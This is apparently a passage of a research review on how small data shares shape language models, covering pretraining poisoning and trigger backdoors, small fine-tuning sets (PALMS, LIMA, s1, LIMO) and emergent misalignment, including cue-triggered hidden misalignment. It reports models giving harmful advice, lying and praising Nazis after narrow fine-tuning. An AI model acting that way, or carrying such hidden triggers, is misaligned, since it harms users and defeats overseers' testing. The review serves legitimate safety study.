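Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.283, which implies an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they made 10,000 biographies that appeared with very different frequencies and together made up 1% of the data. They then looked for the rarest biographies that each model could recall at least 80% of the time. As model size increased, this threshold frequency fell with an exponent of 1.152, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer, rather than the predicted 19 times.

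The frequency that matters is how often each fact appears. When a 410-million-parameter model failed to learn 1.28 million biographies, the team deleted half of them and repeated the rest to fill the same share of the data. Accuracy rose from near zero to 37.5%, but it stayed near zero when they kept 62.5% of the biographies. With real Wikipedia biographies, adding very short versions of the same facts helped the model learn up to twenty times as many, again without raising the overall share. No one has tested this for values, but if they behave like facts, a small body of human writing might have more effect by repeating a few principles often than by covering many topics once.

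The threshold also applies to skills. Gu and colleagues replaced web pages about slopes with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points, and saw a similar jump as the share rose. In a typical run the 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after seeing less than 5% of the possible problems, so it must have learned a procedure and not just a list of answers.

But the capacity argument may apply less strongly to values. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million facts, each useful only when a particular person comes up. A habit such as admitting uncertainty is a single pattern that helps predict many answers, so it could be worth learning at a much lower share.

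### Damage to ordinary text

A small share of bad data can also make a model slightly worse at everything else. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ask how this damage grows with ε, the fraction of training tokens that are poisoned. They compare each poisoned model with a clean model of the same design, trained for the same time, and measure

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text ÷ perplexity of the clean model on clean text) − 1

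so a value of 0.05 means that perplexity on clean text is 5% higher.

A short calculation shows what to expect if everything is smooth. Imagine a model with a single weight θ, whose best value on clean text is θ₀. Near that value, the clean loss is approximately

clean loss ≈ minimum + ½h(θ − θ₀)²

where h is how sharply the loss curves. Let g be the slope of the loss on poisoned text at θ₀. Training on the mixture minimises (1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poisoned loss. At the new minimum the slope of this sum is zero, which for small ε means

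h(θ − θ₀) + εg ≈ 0, so θ − θ₀ ≈ −εg/h

Putting this shift back into the clean loss gives

extra clean loss ≈ ½h × (εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h)

The weight moves in proportion to ε, but the clean loss is flat at the bottom of its curve, so a small movement raises it only in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of weights. For small changes, the relative rise in perplexity is almost equal to the extra loss, so Δ should also grow as ε². Only the share matters in this calculation, because doubling both the clean and the poisoned text leaves the mixture, and therefore the minimum of its loss, unchanged.

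The measurements did not follow this rule. The team trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with different amounts of poison and found that the damage roughly followed Δ ≈ C × ε^a, with an exponent a that was not a whole number and that varied with model size and training time. Smaller exponents mean that tiny amounts of poison do more harm than the smooth calculation predicts. With ε = 0.001 and C = 1:

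- If a = 2, then Δ = 0.001² = 0.000001, a rise in perplexity of 0.0001%.
- If a = 0.5, then Δ = √0.001 ≈ 0.032, a rise of about 3.2%.

The second figure is about 32,000 times the first. The exponent a also determines how much cleaning the data helps. Removing 90% of the poison cuts the damage by a factor of 100 if a = 2, but only by a factor of about 3 if a = 0.5.

Halder and colleagues derived the value 0.5 from a simplified model that they solve exactly, and did not measure it in a language model. In their language models, the exponent started near 1 early in training, then fell in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. An exponent of exactly 1 can arise because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. The clean loss still has a slope there, so a small shift in the weights changes it in direct proportion to ε. A fractional exponent implies that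 at least one assumption of the smooth calculation fails in some other way.

Their simplified model, a linear regression, shows how this could happen. Each example carries information about one of many weights, and a few rare examples carry far more information than the rest. The training method caps the influence of any one example at τ. A higher cap preserves more of the information in rare clean examples, but it also lets each poisoned example do more harm.

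The best compromise depends on how much clean data there is for each weight. If a weight has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can shift it by an amount proportional to τ. This happens to a fraction of the weights proportional to ε, so the damage grows as ετ². If every weight has many clean examples, they dilute the poison to an error of about ετ on each weight, and the damage grows as (ετ)². With the best cap in each case, Halder and colleagues find that the exponent on ε is q/(q + 2) when clean examples are scarce and 2 − 2/q when they are plentiful, where q describes how rare extreme examples are. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. The same small share of poison therefore does more damage when few clean examples bear on each weight.

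The team has not verified the assumptions needed to apply this to language models, and they warn that the law they measured may not hold for very small ε. Their experiments used larger shares of poisoned data than most research on attacks.

The law also describes only the quality of clean text. The poisoned documents contained a trigger, followed by random characters in one version and French text in the other, but the law does not describe whether the model learned to respond to it. In the largest model of Souly and colleagues, the backdoor worked reliably with poison making up only 0.00016% of the tokens. Even with a = 0.5 and C = 1, the formula would predict a rise in clean perplexity of only about 0.13%. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a developer who monitored only general text quality would probably miss the backdoor.

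### Why the results differ from the 250-document experiment

The four experiments differ in what the rest of the data did to the small part, and in what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Trigger in the test | Competition from the rest of the data | Measure | Best predictor of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Yes | Almost none, since clean text lacks the trigger | Gibberish after the trigger | Number of poisoned documents |
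| Graf and colleagues | No | Probably little, since few pages compare the two companies | Preference for the promoted company | Number of poisoned tokens, up to a plateau |
| Gu and colleagues | No | Web text competes for limited capacity | Exact recall of facts | Frequency of each fact |
| Halder and colleagues | No | All clean text | Perplexity on clean text | Share of poisoned tokens, in theory |

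Some of the disagreement between share and count disappears when models of different sizes are compared, because a threshold that is really a share can look like a nearly constant count. In the main runs of Souly and colleagues, training text grew in proportion to model size. In the biography experiments, the lowest frequency at which a model could learn a fact fell slightly faster than model size grew. If both patterns held, a model ten times larger would train on ten times as much text but could learn facts 14 times rarer, so it would need about 30% fewer occurrences of each.

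For a model of fixed size, adding clean text barely affected the backdoor, while repeating the biographies more times at a fixed share of the data barely helped the model learn them. The most likely reason for the difference is that all 250 poisoned documents teach the same simple rule, which takes up very little capacity, while the biographies teach more than a million unrelated facts.

None of these experiments tested a minority of examples against a majority that showed the opposite behaviour on the same prompts. A small share of human data meant to hold values in place would be in that position in a training set written mostly by AI.

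## Changing a model's manner with a thousand curated examples

A developer can fine-tune a model on human-written examples alone, so even a very small set can make up 100% of the data at that stage. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tried this in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, using 80 hand-written answers that followed a chosen set of values.

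### Eighty answers about values

The two researchers worked at OpenAI with GPT-3, a family of models that had been pretrained but had not learned to act as assistants. They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each, using US law and international human rights law as a guide. For example, the model should not diagnose illnesses or recommend treatments, and it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective. They do not claim that these positions suit every culture.

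The researchers then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions were about broad subjects such as history, science and government policy. Only ten dealt with topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The researchers supplied outlines for those ten answers and edited the other seventy to fit the positions.

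They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and went through the examples twice. With four examples in each batch, the largest model needed only 40 weight updates. The test had 40 new questions, five on each topic. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the relevant position, without knowing which model had produced it. The largest model's average ratings were:

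| Topic | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

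The average over all eight topics rose from 2.88 to 3.92, and the effect was greater in larger models. Solaiman and Dennison also ran the answers through software that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The largest model had the highest average toxicity of any size before fine-tuning and the lowest afterwards. Its score changed by about a percentage point or less on most of 18 standard tests of ability, such as arithmetic and trivia.

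Thirty-four of the 40 test questions resembled nothing in the training set, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. When a user asked how to treat cancer, the original model gave dietary advice and attacked oncologists, while the fine-tuned model recommended seeing a doctor and outlined the usual treatments. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that GPT-3 drew on pretraining text with attitudes similar to those in the 80 examples. If so, the examples only had to make the model more likely to express values it had already learned. But GPT-3's pretraining text contains many other attitudes, and the researchers note that the same method could in theory make the model support nearly any position.

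It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from values. As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The toxicity scores of these control models fell between those of the original and the values-trained models. But the passages were not answers to questions. The values-trained models learned from 80 examples that all showed a calm, factual answer, and a model that learned only this manner would probably also have seemed less toxic and earned higher ratings. A better control would use equally polished answers that took either no position or the opposite positions. Solaiman and Dennison suggest using opposite positions in future work.

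The same doubt applies to their estimate of how many examples the method needs. In early trials on the largest model, performance levelled off at around 60 examples, but they measured performance by punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all. These are matters of manner, so the estimate doesn't show that 60 examples are enough to teach a value.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

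Two years later Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used a similar approach to build a general assistant. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without any preference training or reinforcement learning. People had written almost all of the data:

- 400 questions and answers came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.
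- 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow.
- 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing.
- 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks.
- The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves, in a uniform and helpful tone.

The set contained about 750,000 tokens. The researchers chose a version of the model saved between the fifth and tenth passes through the data, so it had processed each example several times.

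Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These figures include ties, and LIMA lost to GPT-4 in most comparisons. But the workers tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

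Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Stack Exchange data and found that using sixteen times as much data did not improve its answers, as scored by ChatGPT. Training it on better answers raised the score by about half a point on a six-point scale. A few examples of a new kind also made a large difference. LIMA's training set had no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in a live test. After the researchers added 30 multi-turn conversations and fine-tuned again, it failed on 1 of 46.

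Zhou and colleagues see this as support for what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the training that makes it an assistant, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the model can already write in many ways, and fine-tuning trains it to use one of them.

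If the hypothesis is right, a model should stop improving soon after it has learned the format. Performance that kept rising well beyond that point would count against the hypothesis, as would substantial new knowledge or skills acquired in fine-tuning. The hypothesis is harder to apply to values, because a habit such as honesty is neither knowledge nor a format.

### Accuracy keeps improving after style has settled

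Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that LIMA's tests mostly measured style. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems of the same kind, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers under the same instructions as in the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time.

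This mismatch is striking, but it appeared in only one of the two tasks, and the rater was a language model. On the other task, questions that require several steps of reasoning, the copy trained on that task was more accurate (36% against 21%), and GPT-4o also preferred its answers (57% to 20%).

The stronger evidence against the hypothesis comes from adding more examples. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, following instructions and multi-step questions. Performance roughly followed a power law:

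P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. The rule must break down eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it showed no early plateau of the kind the hypothesis predicts.

They then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions by type. Formatting mistakes largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the largest training sets. So the hypothesis seems to hold for manner but to be wrong, or at least incomplete, about ability.

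Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that the original wording is too vague to test, because it never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities", and proposes a measure instead:

complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so the measure puts all of these on a single scale. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but a very long one from scratch. This was true for some tasks, where a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file, was enough for strong performance. But models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the highest scores.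 After post-training, much shorter programs were enough. The critics are therefore right that post-training contributes substantially, even if much of its contribution is to make existing abilities easier to reach.

The word "superficial" may also be misleading about where in the model the change happens. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that post-training changed weights in a model's early layers and affected the quality of its judgments, not just the format of its output. The paper still supports the hypothesis on a narrower point, that post-training leaves the model's internal representation of the text largely intact.

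### Values as a mixture of manner and ability

LIMA's safety results suggest that values depend on both manner and ability. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the assistant partly or fully rejecting a harmful request and explaining why. When Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, it responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it.

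The model had learned how to refuse, but it didn't always recognise when it should. The manner of refusing is a simple pattern that a handful of examples can show, but recognising disguised harm takes an understanding of the situation, which depends more on what the model already knows. Raghavendra and colleagues did not test values, but if this kind of judgment behaves like reasoning in their experiments, it would keep improving with more examples long after the tone of the refusals had stopped changing. PALMS had a larger effect on larger models, which is consistent with this, since they are better able to apply a value to a new case.

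This also makes values harder to measure. A rater may credit a model with values when it has mostly learned to be polite and balanced. When judging answers to mathematics problems, GPT-4o similarly preferred well-presented ones that were often wrong. Ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that a small human-written set has given a model the intended values.

### Reasoning models and AI-written solutions

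In early 2025 two teams applied the same idea to reasoning. Both started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, and fine-tuned it to work through problems at length before answering.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. They selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, and fine-tuned a model on these questions with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the original and with models trained on other selections from the same pool.

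| Fine-tuning data | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | General mathematics (MATH500) | PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 examples at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the 1,000 selected examples worked about as well as training on the full set. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gap between the two amounts to one problem, and the advantage over a random selection amounts to four problems.

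An automatic check judged only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions to be correct, yet training on them made the model much better. The model presumably learned how to reason through a problem at length, with frequent checks, rather than the solutions themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise suggest that the model could already reason after pretraining and that their examples "activated" this ability, and they compare the result to the superficial alignment hypothesis. A thousand examples did not reach the limit of what fine-tuning can do, however. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800,000 examples, and it solved 72.6% of the AIME problems.

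Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, selected 817 hard mathematics problems from tens of millions. They collected official and expert-written solutions, added others from DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen models, and kept those with the clearest and most carefully checked reasoning. Fine-tuning on this set raised the AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning on 100,000 less carefully chosen examples instead lowered it to 6.5%. The starting score of 16.5% is lower than in *s1*, which used the same model, probably because the teams sampled its answers differently.

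The result depended heavily on pretraining. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0%. Qwen1.5 is an older model of the same size, and its pretraining included less mathematical text, of lower quality. The examples seem to have worked on the newer model because it already had most of the ability it needed.

Human solutions were not essential. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues took 500 problems from past AIME competitions, had DeepSeek R1 write all the solutions, and reached 51.5%. The *s1* team later replaced Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek R1's for a new version of their model, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

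A small AI-written set can therefore change how a model reasons about as much as LIMA's mostly human-written set changed how its model answered. Neither team compared human-written and AI-written data at equal cost, and neither was trying to change values. But nothing in these results suggests that human authorship gives a small dataset special influence. If a thousand human-written answers can set a model's tone or refusal habits, a thousand AI-written ones probably can too.

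### Small sets and newer models

The evidence since then is mixed. *LIMI* (2025) applies the approach to agents and reports an average score of 73.5% on agent tasks after fine-tuning a model on 78 examples. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%. (*LIMI* gives the difference as 53.7 percentage points, but it is 25.7 points, or about 54% in relative terms.) The two datasets differ in content as well as size, so the comparison is stronger evidence that well-chosen examples help than that additional ones are useless.

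For smaller models, quantity seems to matter more. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compares about 1,000 carefully selected reasoning examples with 1,000 random ones. On hard mathematics problems, the selected set led to a score of 33.6% and the random set to 28.4%. Selection therefore added about 5 points, even with the unfair advantage that the researchers had chosen examples resembling the test questions. Doubling the number of examples to 2,000 added about 7 points.

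Developers have continued to use far larger sets. The fine-tuning sets in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a project on mathematics and code, ranged from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Olmo 3 Think used roughly as many examples as the largest of these sets.

Solaiman and Dennison predicted that larger models would need fewer examples to produce the same change in behaviour. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers an indirect check with three Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Tripling the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss on held-out examples by about 20% for one subject, leasing, and about 8% for another, security. Proportionally, the larger models benefited about as much from the extra data as the smallest did.

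This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the range of sizes is narrow and loss is a poor measure of how well a model behaves. In the LIMA experiments, the model's answers improved while its predictions of held-out text got worse. A lower loss on leasing questions is also weak evidence that a model holds a value.

### Whether the changes would last

All of these experiments tested the model soon after fine-tuning on the small set, with no further training towards opposing behaviour. PALMS and LIMA also started with models that had never been trained as assistants, so the new examples had no earlier post-training to overcome. The examples within each small set also rarely contradicted one another. LIMA's 13 refusals made up only 1.3% of the data, but none of the other 987 examples answered a harmful request. If hundreds of them had shown the assistant complying with such requests,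 the 13 refusals might have had little effect.

The *s1* and *LIMO* experiments give some reason to doubt that a small set of examples would have a lasting effect. Their starting model had already gone through extensive post-training, and about a thousand new examples still changed how it approached problems. Training *s1* took 26 minutes on 16 processors. If a model's way of reasoning is that easy to change late in training, the manner it learned from an earlier thousand human-written examples may be just as easy to replace. However, the new examples extended what the model could do and did not contradict values it had already learned. None of the teams tested whether those values would survive later fine-tuning that conflicted with them.

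## Broad misbehaviour from a narrow set of bad answers

In LIMA and the experiments that followed it, about a thousand examples changed a model in roughly the way the examples showed. But in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad answers to one kind of request, it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The harmful answers need no trigger, so they reflect a disposition. Other researchers have since removed most of them with a few hundred good examples. Both the effect and the fix matter for human anchors, which are supposed to protect dispositions with little data.

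### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code and the assistant's answers. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to programming.

A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions the team picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with the eight questions, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned, so the 20% figure probably overstates the effect.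 The effect also varied a great deal between questions. When the user offered to grant the model a wish, its average score was 32 points lower than that of a model trained on secure code, but the gap was less than 3 points when the user complained of boredom.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's replication the secure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.2% of the time. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned from what the answers implied about the assistant,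 since someone who slips flaws into code unasked probably means harm, unlike someone who provides them for teaching.

The second control can also produce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the teaching version, then placed the test questions inside text about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never when the questions appeared without that text. For GPT-4o, the rate with the class text was only 0.3%.

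### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), found that wrong answers also cause broad misalignment in eight other fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field the team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In every field, fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused more broad misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Correct answers did not cause it. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about cars, its suggestions to a user who needed money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

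The loss of safety training during fine-tuning can't fully explain the misbehaviour. The team also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the wrong answers misaligned it to a similar degree.

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often match them to recognisable concepts. The researchers looked for features that became more active after training on bad answers, then "steered" the model by strengthening or weakening one feature at a time while it wrote.

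Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The team named the most powerful one "toxic persona" because in pretraining text it responded mostly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. It also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of experiments. Several of the others related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

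Wang and colleagues conclude that a model probably learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. Fine-tuning could make bad answers about cars more probable by teaching the model thousands of separate wrong facts, or by strengthening a character who gives bad advice on everything. The second change is much simpler, and it affects the model's answers on every subject.

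A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates how cheap such a change might be. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the assistant is a helpful character rather than a malicious one, and that the malicious character is 50 times as likely to give the wrong answers in the training set. By Bayes' rule, each wrong answer divides the odds by 50:

999 to 1 → about 20 to 1 → about 1 to 2.5

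After two wrong answers, the malicious character is already the more likely one. Real fine-tuning takes far more than two examples, but when thousands of wrong answers share one explanation, each makes that explanation more likely.

Reinforcement learning provided more direct evidence that the change is easy to specify. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four fields. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, but the model still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". Soligo and colleagues also found that training reached general misalignment more efficiently and stably than misalignment confined to the training subject, as cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues,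 2026).

The persona account leaves much unexplained. The feature is strong evidence that the model represents something like a malicious character, but no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any model's misbehaviour, and that pattern varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to harm the user.

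### Repair with a few hundred good answers

The change was just as easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with 6,000 insecure-code examples and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of updates. That is about 140 examples, although the team variously give the number as 120, 200 and "a few hundred".

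The repair was less complete than these rates suggest. After retraining on health advice, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than after retraining on secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading without fully undoing the original training. In a broader test, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 updates (720 examples).

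On a hopeful reading, a developer using human anchors may not need to cover every situation. If good answers about health can restore good behaviour on questions about power or money, a few hundred careful human-written examples might protect values on subjects far from their own. People can write that many, and PALMS used only 80.

If a few hundred good examples can switch a model back to a helpful character, a similar number of bad ones might switch it away again, including from values it learned in midtraining. The repair also didn't require human-written text, since GPT-4o had written the good answers. The model already had a helpful character to return to from its earlier post-training. A model trained mostly on subtly misaligned AI-written text might not have one, and a few hundred good examples would then have to build it.

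Human-written data can also cause misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, using either the answers readers had rated highest or those rated lowest. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the lowest-rated answers caused more. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten updates on harmless human-written datasets. This may be because people write differently from the model, so their answers produce large errors and change the weights in ways unrelated to values. Human data meant to hold values in place may need to be consistent and well matched to the assistant's role.

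### How much of the data has to be bad

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, so the two competed directly, which was mostly missing from the poisoning experiments. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. For code, 75% of the answers had to be incorrect, and even then the misalignment was mild. The toxic-persona feature became more active with only 5% incorrect data, when the model still gave no misaligned answers.

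Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, reported similar tests on GPT-4o in coding, finance, health and law, with 10% to 90% of the answers correct. In the last three fields, accuracy rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct answers and then levelled off. Behaviour on general moral questions was less affected. It became noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and no mixture of code affected it. The team conclude that 10% incorrect data causes a dramatic loss of safety, but their own measurements of moral alignment do not support this.

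Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations rather than with secure code. The table compares the results for GPT-4o on standard test questions.

| Experiment | Bad answers | Rest of the data | Share of bad answers that caused misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | 75% (mild) |
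| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong advice on health, finance or law | Correct advice in the same field | More than 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong code | Correct code | None, up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful conversations | None, up to 90% (rate below 0.4%) |

The two figures for health advice are far apart, perhaps partly because the teams measured misalignment differently. Ouyang and colleagues set the model to always give its most probable answer, so a harmful answer it would otherwise give one time in twenty would almost never appear. Neither 25% nor 75% should be read as a fixed threshold.

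Both teams found that bad advice did more damage than bad code. This may be because advice is closer to the test questions, many of which ask what someone should do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly in some cases and did not remove it. This seems to conflict with the last row of the table, but the same similarity may explain it. A model can easily learn to write bad code and still be helpful in conversation because the two look so different, whereas bad financial advice already looks like ordinary conversation and is harder to keep separate from it.

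It also matters which clean examples a developer adds. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of preventing the effect during fine-tuning. The best overall was to mix in examples from a general instruction dataset, choosing those where an aligned model and a misaligned one differed most in how well they predicted the text. Such examples should counter the unwanted change more directly than text that both models predict equally well.

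Most of these mixtures give some reason to think a small human share could hold values in place. In several of them, 10% to 25% good data kept behaviour on standard questions close to normal, although the rest was bad. But the bad data was narrow, and the model was aligned before this training began. In a mostly AI-written training set, the AI-written and human-written parts would cover the same everyday requests, so the model could less easily limit each part's influence to separate kinds of request.

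### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Dilution can also hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated their tests after adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which makes an ordinary question look slightly like the training data. With this instruction, GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code did so 25.0% of the time. Without the instruction, the same models almost never gave a misaligned answer.

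They found the same pattern with recipes. They trained a GPT-4o model on 6,000 recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions well. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

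The clean examples had in effect turned a disposition into a backdoor triggered by fish or code, much as in Clarke and colleagues' bird-name experiment. A minority of good data could therefore make a model look safe in standard tests while it still misbehaves on prompts that resemble the bad majority. For a model trained mostly on AI-written text, those prompts could be very common.

Good examples were more effective when they came after the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. The misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, and a developer who ran only the standard test would have seen almost nothing wrong. The order of the data had a similar effect on the Llama backdoors.

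### Some examples matter more than others

Every threshold above treats one bad answer as equal to another. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which they trained on up to 5,900 pieces of bad advice from the datasets of Wang and colleagues. They estimated the effect of each example with an influence function:

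influence of example m = −gᵀ H⁻¹ gₘ

Here gₘ is the gradient of the loss on example m, g is the gradient of the harmful behaviour, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. An example scores highly if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes harmful answers to the test questions more likely. Calculating H exactly would take too much compute, so the team approximated it, then checked the scores by retraining the model on different selections of data.

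Training on all the bad career advice made about 45% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. A model trained only on the low-scoring examples still became misaligned, but these examples seem to have diluted the effect of the others.

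The team could not say what makes an example influential. Confident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but the link was only moderate, and selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. A standard filter for harmful content also predicted the effect less well. The most influential examples differed between model families. A developer probably could not pick out the most effective human-written examples by reading them, and might have to choose again for each new model. It is unknown whether good examples vary in influence as much as bad ones do.

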